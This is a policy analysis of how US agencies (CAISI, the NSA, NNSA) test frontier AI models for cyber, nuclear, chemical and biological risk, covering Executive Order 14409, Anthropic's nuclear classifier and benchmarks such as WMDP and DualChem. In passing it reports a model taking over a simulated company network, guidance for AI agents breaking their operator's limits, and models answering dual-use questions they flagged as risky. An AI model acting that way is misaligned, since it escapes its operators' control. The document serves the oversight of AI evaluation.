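These agreements were voluntary. The earlier ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within days, CAISI took down the web page announcing the new ones. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). The newspaper's sources described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and the president's national security aides.

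### Why Claude Mythos started the dispute

The fight was over who should evaluate new models. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that took over UK AISI's simulated company network in April, had made the question urgent. It could also find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic delayed publication and gave a preview to 150 organisations and people in cyber defence so they could start fixing the flaws.

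The NSA works with undisclosed flaws because it both breaks into foreign computers and protects American government ones. Early access to Mythos allowed NIST to test it, but the NSA could also use it for this work. The agency was already testing Mythos by mid-May, according to several people cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and argued that keeping the most capable hacking tools from it would be "insane". Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cyber security as national cyber director, went further and proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies.

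The agencies also have an advantage in measuring uplift, which UK AISI left out of its hardest cyber test. The NSA monitors foreign hackers, so it can estimate how much a model would add to their skills.

But Himes was arguing for early access, which the NSA could have without running the evaluations. He also said the Commerce Department should have a role. Commerce officials were resisting the proposed intelligence centre, and they had a reasonable case because CAISI already had agreements in place and a head start in staff and infrastructure. Uren adds that the companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's field. He thinks the agencies should contribute wherever they have special expertise but should not be in charge of the whole assessment.

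Industry mostly sided with CAISI. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, described it as "the right institutional home" for evaluation, and in early June OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. Companies may prefer a small partner with no powers to an agency that can classify what it finds. Anthropic had a more particular reason to be wary of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the agency, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic was fighting the label through legal complaints.

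That quarrel also weakens the argument that an intelligence agency would have more secure access. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a later Anthropic model after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump settled the dispute largely in the agencies' favour, though not in the way Cairncross had proposed. In May he rejected a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it. That draft gave the government 90 days with a model before its release. The order he signed on 2 June gives it 30 days, which his adviser David Sacks called a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release.

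Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with frontier models. The section's opening clause puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gives them 60 days. They must consult several other officials, the last of whom is the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI.

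Clause (a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn its own model's score. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. NIST, the government's measurement agency, may comment on the benchmark, but it is not on this list and has no stated part in setting the threshold.

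The text is clear that the director sets the threshold, but less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it. The director makes "such a determination", which refers to the determination of the threshold in the sentence before. Under clause (b), developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets that threshold. Commentators generally read the text as giving both jobs to the NSA, and in practice they are probably right, since few other officials could run a secret benchmark.

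**Clause (b)** sets out a voluntary framework in three parts. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protection for their trade secrets. They can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so they can secure critical infrastructure.

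The deadline in the order falls earlier than public release, although press reports often describe the 30 days as a review before that release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March and to the public in May. The government's 30 days would start on 1 March and run out before the banks get the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered five would still be within the framework. The third part of the clause matters commercially because a bank that has the model in April can repair its software before criminals get the same tool. Hickok objects that an intelligence agency would help decide who gets this advantage.

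Under clause (c), the section can't be read as creating a compulsory licence or permit for AI models. A company can release a model without giving the government access to it, but it can't avoid the assessment if the NSA can get the model another way. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," wrote Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, in a post that Breaking Defense quotes.

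The Congressional Research Service found several gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the problem. The order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new funding. It also gathers sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, which would make those systems an attractive target for spies.

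Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is about using AI rather than testing it. Its main instruction, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, is to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on protecting data centres and AI technology, possibly through joint testing. Together, the two documents make the NSA an evaluator of frontier models, a customer for them and an adviser to their makers.

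### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The officials included Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the newspaper's account. The pause was to last while the government put the order into effect. During that time, CAISI would keep testing and share its findings inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

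Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and did not oppose a role for it. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and CAISI to publish "to the extent possible". His main argument was that classified reports would be no use to American businesses. CAISI's published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and its reports of security weaknesses in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had helped those businesses decide what to avoid.

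Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, sent the commerce secretary a harsher letter on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He first criticised the turnover in CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study that subject and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

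The halt was not complete. Khanna's letter cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, published by CAISI and UK AISI in July, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST also continued to publish general guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, for example, describes the agency's plans for managing AI incidents, which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants. The administration seems to have been much more comfortable with advice on how to test than with assessments of American companies' models.

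The pause also means CAISI loses any corrections outsiders would have sent. UK AISI disclosed the router fault in its hardest cyber range, so readers could discount the result. If one of CAISI's tests has a similar fault, someone inside the government would now have to find it.

### A framework nobody outside has seen

The officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month. The order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require the framework for dealing with companies to be secret. Two months later it was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it barred companies from sharing models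 with foreign governments. Such a ban could stop UK AISI from seeing American models before release.

Two exclusions did become known. The vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which cites a Politico report. The White House also told companies that it would leave out open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter, according to the ExecutiveGov article *Tim Kosiba*.

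The second exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after a bad test result, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. The administration may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to burden the developers of open models, and a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over Chinese companies anyway. CAISI can still test open-weight models without permission, as it did with DeepSeek and Kimi K3, but only after their release.

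The NSA wanted more than the framework offered. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in late August that the agency was seeking "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA could use a company's hosted service, run a model on government computers, or use one to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these uses would be evaluation. Kosiba did not name any companies, would not confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model, and did not indicate whether the voluntary scheme had started to work. Three months after the order, the public could not tell whether the new arrangement had produced any verdicts.

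### Joint guidance, and a new line of command

In October, CAISI, the NSA's AI centre and CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). (A recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which also explains CAISI's latest name.) The document contains ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models.

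The joint guidance on AI incident response is the best public evidence that the civilian centre and the intelligence agency can divide the work sensibly. The practices draw on CAISI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models and on established methods for handling cyber incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies also advise companies to bring in independent auditors and ask them to report incidents and near misses to both CAISI and the NSA. Such reports could give CAISI real cases to check its tests against. But general advice contains no secrets and embarrasses no particular company, so it was probably easier to produce together than more sensitive work would be.

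That month, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

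In November AP described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told it that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still had no permanent director. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

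Informal reporting weakens the credibility of CAISI's findings even if nobody alters them. If the White House instructed CAISI's staff in writing, Congress could later ask for the document. A phone call leaves no record, so readers can't tell whether it influenced a favourable finding. More broadly, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that choosing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the president's new AI force shows that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks consumer protection, privacy and civil rights suffer as a result.

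### One agency as author and examiner

The NSA writes a secret standard and, on the usual reading of the order, decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. Unlike a civilian institute, the NSA can compare a model's performance with real operations and real targets, and so find out how often its benchmark is wrong. It may well do this conscientiously, but nobody outside the agency can see whether it does.

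The NSA's interests could bias its judgement. It might want a capable model for its own operations and hesitate to draw attention to what the model can do. Or it might set the threshold low to get early access to more models. These interests would have opposite effects, and there is no public evidence that either has affected a decision. Outsiders cannot check for such bias because the test results are classified.

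How much an error matters depends on what the label leads to. Under the order, it leads only to a voluntary offer of access, so a company that gets the label by mistake loses very little. The government's actions that summer suggested a stricter system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By then, members of Congress were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). If a secret score can contribute to a shutdown, the company needs some way to contest the score.

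Publishing the test tasks would risk showing adversaries which attacks the government can recognise, and there is another good reason to keep them secret. The NSA might test whether a model can find flaws that the agency knows about and the software's makers do not. Such a test would be an excellent measure of new ability, since the answers could not have been in the training data, but it could not be published. Semafor's columnist adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking ability has strategic value, so a government would want to keep that knowledge private in any case.

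He also suspects there is little to hide yet, because the science of AI safety is young and the private sector knows more about it than the government does. This is a strange defence of secrecy, because immature methods need more outside criticism than established ones.

De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the methods classified. American export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them. The comparison is helpful, but AI capabilities are harder to define than key length, which anyone can check. A threshold such as "able to attack a defended company network" means little without a description of the network and its defences, and a detailed description begins to reveal the test. She also proposes a public screen based on computing power, which is easy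 to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do.

UK AISI publishes some details of its cyber tests without revealing the solutions, including how many steps a range has, which defences it left out and how often each model succeeded. The NSA could do the same for a sample of its benchmark, or for an older version it no longer uses. It could also publish how many models it has assessed and how many crossed its capability threshold. None of this would reveal to an adversary which exploits the agency can detect.

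The order also limits its classified benchmark to cyber attacks, the kind of misuse that civilians can test best without secrecy. Section 3 provides no benchmark, threshold or early access for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a civilian proxy is most likely to be wrong. Those subjects remain with CAISI and the agencies that joined TRAINS. The order solves the national security problem of how the NSA can see powerful hacking tools early, but it does much less to help verify AI capabilities.

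### Outside assessors and a law for CAISI

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that cleared agencies make the final decision. Private organisations, often universities or non-profits, run these centres under long-term government contracts. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is one. NIST itself sponsors another, for cyber security, which the non-profit MITRE runs. So the government could start without building a new institution.

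The remedy would work only if the centres wrote their own tests. The better proxy in the earlier invented example catches 80% of dangerous models, so it misses 4 out of 20. A research centre that ran the same benchmark again would catch errors in how it was run, but would miss more or less the same 4. If the centre instead wrote a separate test that also caught 80%, and the two tests failed for unrelated reasons, only 4% of dangerous models (20% of 20%) would get past both, which is an average of less than one of the 20. Real tests would do worse, because the two teams would have read the same research and perhaps the same intelligence.

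Adding a second test also raises more false alarms. Each test in the example wrongly flags 30% of harmless models, or 24 out of 80. If failing either test is enough for a flag, about 41 of the 80 would be flagged. That many false alarms would be intolerable if a flag meant a ban, but they are acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look.

Independence is harder to secure. Research centres take no money from AI developers, which removes one conflict of interest, but most of their money comes from the government, often from the Defense Department. A centre that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. The government could reduce this pressure by giving the work to a centre with a civilian sponsor, such as NIST's existing centre, and by letting it report any disagreement directly to the intelligence committees in Congress, whose members can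 read classified reports and do not work for the president.

A statute would help with a different weakness, CAISI's dependence on the executive branch. The executive branch created the centre and can rename it, replace its director and silence it, and in 2026 the administration did all three. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills that would have given the institute a legal basis, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, but Congress passed neither.

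More recent proposals focus on duties for companies and the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation before certain models are released. It also describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, with rules on transparency, assessment and security testing. De Mooy also mentions an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents.

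The largest gap in the current system is that companies can decline evaluation. Making evaluation compulsory would close that gap, but it would not settle who does the evaluating or who may read the results. To protect CAISI, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and require an unclassified summary of each evaluation, with a classified annex where necessary. A determined president could still leave the centre short of staff or appoint a compliant director, but would have to do so more openly.

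Congress could also give CAISI's cleared staff the right to see the NSA's benchmark scores. CAISI could then run its own open tests on the same models and count how often those tests missed a capability the NSA had found. It could publish that error rate without revealing any of the benchmark's questions.

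## Nuclear weapons knowledge: tests run by the US Department of Energy

CAISI and the NSA could compete over cyber testing because both knew how to do it. Nuclear weapons leave much less room for a civilian rival. Most of the relevant knowledge belongs to the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the American warhead stockpile and tries to stop other countries and terrorists from getting the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* web page, the department, through NNSA, leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

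### Why a civilian tester lacks the answer key

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information on how to design, manufacture or use nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. This definition depends on the subject of the information, so the government has argued that the law applies even to facts that private citizens work out for themselves. No court has finally settled that claim. An AI model that produces a correct design detail on a company's server may therefore have generated Restricted Data, and the company's staff would not know it.

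A civilian tester can write questions about weapons design from books and declassified papers, but cannot tell where those sources are wrong. If a published figure is mistaken, the tester will mark a model right for repeating it and wrong for working out the true figure. Only results from past nuclear tests, which the tester is not allowed to see, would expose the mistake.

Asking a cleared scientist to check the answers creates a different problem, because confirming an answer can disclose a secret. Suppose a model answers the same design question ten times and gives three different answers. Someone building a weapon can do little with them without knowing which to trust. If the scientist marks one as correct, that person no longer has to guess. For this reason, the Energy Department tells its cleared staff not to comment on whether published claims about weapons are accurate.

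Even a total score can reveal the answer key. Suppose a company knows the 100 questions in a test and receives only its model's total, 61. It changes one answer and resubmits the full set. If the total rises to 62, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 60, the old one was right. The company could repeat this to work out much of the key. The testers can keep the questions secret, round the scores or limit the number of attempts, but then the company learns less about its model.

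### Testing with public knowledge

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives a good idea of how much a company can test without classified information. OpenAI recruited nine nuclear and radiological specialists to question a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They held 42 conversations and rated how much each would help someone make a weapon. The final ratings were 32 low and 10 medium. OpenAI also ran two multiple-choice tests, one of 222 questions on nuclear engineering and one of 87 on more specialised knowledge. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote the questions for both.

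OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it said that it could not properly assess certain steps because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

Specialists first rated four of the conversations as high risk, and other specialists then lowered all four ratings. The lower ratings may have been right, but only conversations rated high or above got this second review. If a specialist had wrongly rated a conversation low, nobody would have checked it again. The procedure could therefore correct false alarms but not missed dangers, which are the more likely error when reviewers lack the secret facts.

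OpenAI has since given the subject a lower priority. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's main safety policy, lists nuclear and radiological risk as a research category, meaning that it could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The policy itself, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three other areas, including biology and chemistry. Nuclear risk still appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law.

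There is a reasonable argument for the lower priority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from an association of major AI developers, points to the physical barriers and mature security that protect nuclear materials and facilities. A chatbot cannot supply the material for a bomb. The experts the forum consulted also said that weapons development was hard to advance without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The forum therefore concentrated on the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites, and on dangers such as the theft of material.

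Civilians can contribute much more to that work, since a guard rota or a plant's computer network involves few weapons secrets. But the forum avoided the question of what models know about weapons design, and the need for nuclear material is a weaker barrier for a state that can produce its own. Testing that knowledge still requires someone who knows the correct answers.

### NNSA, Anthropic and the nuclear classifier

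Anthropic does not test its models' nuclear weapons knowledge itself and relies on NNSA to do so. It has given both February and April 2024 as the start of the partnership. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April and would test Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

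After a year of these tests, the two sides began to build a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes its purpose as telling a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy who wants weapons secrets. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they made it:

1. NNSA used its red-teaming to draw up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
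2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked the resulting labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Anthropic had the indicators but not the classified knowledge behind them. NNSA had that knowledge, along with the artificial prompts and their labels, but it could not see users' real conversations, which Anthropic kept private. If a spy's conversation went undetected, Anthropic's staff might read it without understanding it, and NNSA's experts would have no access to it.

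The announced accuracy of 96% was measured on the artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, because the classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts but mislabelled only 3.8% of all prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. With 300, about 220 would have been worrying and 80 harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts in the long run would still have roughly a one in eleven chance of flagging none of 80.

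Real traffic has a very different mix of worrying and harmless conversations. Suppose that users hold 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, that ten of them are worrying, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten of the worrying conversations, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. After Anthropic deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it found false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. It handled them with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together.

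The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging because the queries came from outside the artificial set, but Anthropic did not say how many the classifier missed. It also did not say whether its published figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the score too high.

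NNSA's expertise gave Anthropic a useful safeguard, a classifier that identifies what users are asking about. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether Claude could answer their questions correctly. NNSA examined that in its own tests, which remain unpublished.

### A classified test from start to finish

Public documents give only an outline of how these tests run, and the rest has to be inferred. Much of the outline comes from President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* of October 2024. It instructed the Energy Department, acting through NNSA and coordinating closely with CAISI and the NSA, to develop rapid, systematic tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge, including tests that use Restricted Data.

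NNSA can test a model only if the developer agrees and supplies it. The version supplied matters because refusals can hide what a model knows. Anthropic includes versions without safeguards in its automated tests of weapons risk, but it has not specified which version NNSA receives.

NNSA's staff need computers approved for secret material even when their questions contain no secrets, because a correct answer may itself be Restricted Data. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services for the first tests. The Energy Department's own laboratories were the first to run frontier models in classified settings, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, an organisation that places experts in government.

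Weapons scientists can write test questions about the steps they know to be difficult, and can draw on intelligence about what real adversaries have tried. Biden's memorandum called for automated tests, which NNSA would update regularly, and for a system that lets human experts question a model directly. Experts can follow up a promising answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. The testing is still partly a proxy, because nobody will build the weapon to check the model's answers.

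A cleared expert grades the answers by comparing them with classified records. This may be simple for a factual question. For a long conversation, the expert also has to judge how much the model would help a particular kind of attacker. Two experts could disagree about that, as OpenAI's did.

NNSA decides what information may leave the secure site. To protect nuclear secrets, it gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic uses this guidance to develop safeguards but does not publish the results. A metric could be a risk level or a comparison with the previous model. Anthropic could learn from either whether there is cause for concern, but not the technical reasons.

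### Who could notice a mistake

| | What they learn | Mistakes they could notice |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | questions, answers and marks | a wrong answer key or careless marking |
| Developer | general metrics and guidance | a test of the wrong version, or a result far out of line with its other tests |
| Civilian institute | whatever NNSA chooses to share | flaws in the procedure, if it can send cleared observers |
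| Public | that tests took place | practically none |

Poor elicitation is the mistake most likely to go unnoticed. NNSA's scientists know what a good answer looks like, but the developer knows how to get the best out of its model. An engineer from the company could quickly spot a clumsy prompt in the transcript but isn't allowed to read it.

CAISI is in principle better placed than the company because it chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes the Energy Department. But the Energy Department controls access to Restricted Data, and CAISI has not reported seeing NNSA's questions or scores. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists CAISI as a tester for biology but only NNSA for nuclear risk. A foreign institute has even less claim to the results. A British tester with Developed Vetting (DV) has no automatic right to American nuclear secrets, but could consult Britain's own warhead scientists.

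The public cannot tell from Anthropic's paragraph whether NNSA's result was reassuring or alarming. Anthropic could have published the same text whether NNSA found Opus 4.6 useless to a weapons programme or found a serious problem that Anthropic then fixed.

### Whether delegation is enough

The case for leaving this testing to NNSA is strong. It has the classified knowledge needed to judge a model's answers, and its duty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons gives it a reason to look hard for problems. The companies do not need to know the secrets, since Anthropic could build its classifier from a list of indicators without learning why NNSA had chosen them. If the purpose of testing is to make models safer, this arrangement can achieve it without any public verdict.

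The objection to relying on NNSA's tests is that outsiders must trust the result instead of verifying it. NNSA gives them a conclusion at most, without the evidence behind it. NNSA may deserve that trust, but they have no record of its past verdicts to judge by. Its laboratories also have their own interests. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how closely private AI development has become tied to NNSA's infrastructure. A laboratory that depends on a company's models for its research might be slow to call them dangerous. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy around the tests would hide it if it had.

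A more practical weakness is that a company with no nuclear tests of its own cannot easily replace NNSA if a political dispute interrupts the work. This risk became apparent in 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson who confirmed that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The statement did not mention the nuclear tests.

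Four months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear ones. NNSA may still have been testing, and Anthropic may only have reorganised its reporting, because the thresholds in the July card no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons as those in the February card did, only chemical and biological ones. Readers of the February card at least learned that NNSA had a role.

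The government may nevertheless delegate more testing to the Energy Department. Executive Order 14409 gave the department no task, and the department's assignments under NSPM-11 mostly concern the use of AI and the computers it needs. But Horizon suggests that the weapons laboratories could take over some evaluation work if CAISI shrinks. It notes that in 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named the department as one possible place to test chemical, biological and nuclear risks together. Combining the tests there would extend the secrecy of nuclear evaluations to chemical and biological ones, where civilians can do much more themselves.

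NNSA could ask others to take less on trust without releasing any weapons information. Most simply, scientists at a second weapons laboratory could mark a sample of the answers without seeing the first marks. NNSA could then publish how often the two laboratories agreed, along with the date of each test and the model version. Frequent disagreement would be a clear warning that the marking was unreliable, though both laboratories could still make the same mistake.

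CAISI could test how reliably NNSA's experts mark answers without seeing classified information itself. It could plant errors in 30 of 100 answers on ordinary reactor physics, where civilians know the correct answers, and ask the experts to mark all 100. If they found only 20 of the 30 wrong answers, CAISI would have some evidence of how reliable their marking is. It would still have to trust that the classified answer key is correct.

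Elicitation would need a different check. A few of the developer's engineers could get clearances and help NNSA's scientists write prompts at the secure site. If the rules barred the engineers from seeing real weapons questions, they could train the scientists on harmless questions of similar difficulty. NNSA could then compare the model's scores before and after the training. If the scores rose sharply, NNSA would know that its earlier tests had underestimated the model.

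## Biology and chemistry: public tests in place of secret ones

Civilians can write most of the answer key for biology and chemistry tests themselves, whereas nuclear testers outside NNSA have no reliable one. Open journals describe how to grow viruses and synthesise compounds, and many thousands of people use those methods in medicine and industry. Civilian groups have built tests, mostly without classified knowledge, that range from multiple-choice quizzes to an eight-week experiment in a real laboratory. The tests that come closest to an attacker's work are expensive, so there are few of them.

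### Multiple-choice questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides each field into general facts, expert knowledge that could lead towards a weapon, and knowledge of the weapon itself. The test covers only the middle level. Academics and consultants wrote questions on subjects that precede, resemble or form part of the dangerous material, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team then removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls, so that the test would not help an attacker.

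This caution left gaps in WMDP. Its biological threat model covers choosing an agent, designing, building and testing it, and releasing it. For release, the team used only questions about the published history of past attacks, because further detail would have been risky to publish. States that once had weapons programmes studied release in secret trials, so WMDP has the least detail on a subject that governments know far more about than outsiders do.

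Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. WMDP can therefore clear weak models, but few recent models score low enough. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models that anyone can download score between 78 and 86% in biology and between 65 and 77% in chemistry, where guessing would give 25%. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) adds that WMDP mainly measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a procedure.

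A public quiz also loses value as models learn its answers in training. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI and CAISI launched in October 2026, uses private questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts curated DualChem's 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and that reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models. Most answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

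The best models score 67% on DualChem, so it can still distinguish strong models from weaker ones, which WMDP can barely do. To interpret that score, a security official would also need to know how working chemists do on the same questions, and whether the questions the best models get wrong include the steps that are hardest for someone making a weapon. Civilians can test chemists themselves, but to identify the hardest steps they would need to know where real attempts fail.

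Scale AI also examined whether the models should have answered at all. Many of the questions are dual-use, meaning that the same procedure could make a useful material or a harmful one. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even after identifying a question as dual-use. Their ratings of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'. Testers reached these useful findings about safeguards without secret information.

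### Questions for people with laboratory experience

Much laboratory work involves finding out why an experiment failed, which textbooks seldom cover. Virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this troubleshooting skill, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Guessing gives about a one in 16 chance of a correct answer with four statements and one in 1,000 with ten.

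Experts score only 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, according to a developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). By 2025 the leading model already did better than 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

The scoring rule exaggerates the experts' weakness, since a virologist who judges nine statements out of ten correctly gets nothing for the question. The same rule applies to the models, so their lead is real, but the test conditions favoured them because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues as they would in a laboratory. Anthropic also cautions that, although its models now match or beat specialists on some potentially dangerous biological subjects, they cannot necessarily do research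 alone at an expert's level, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026).

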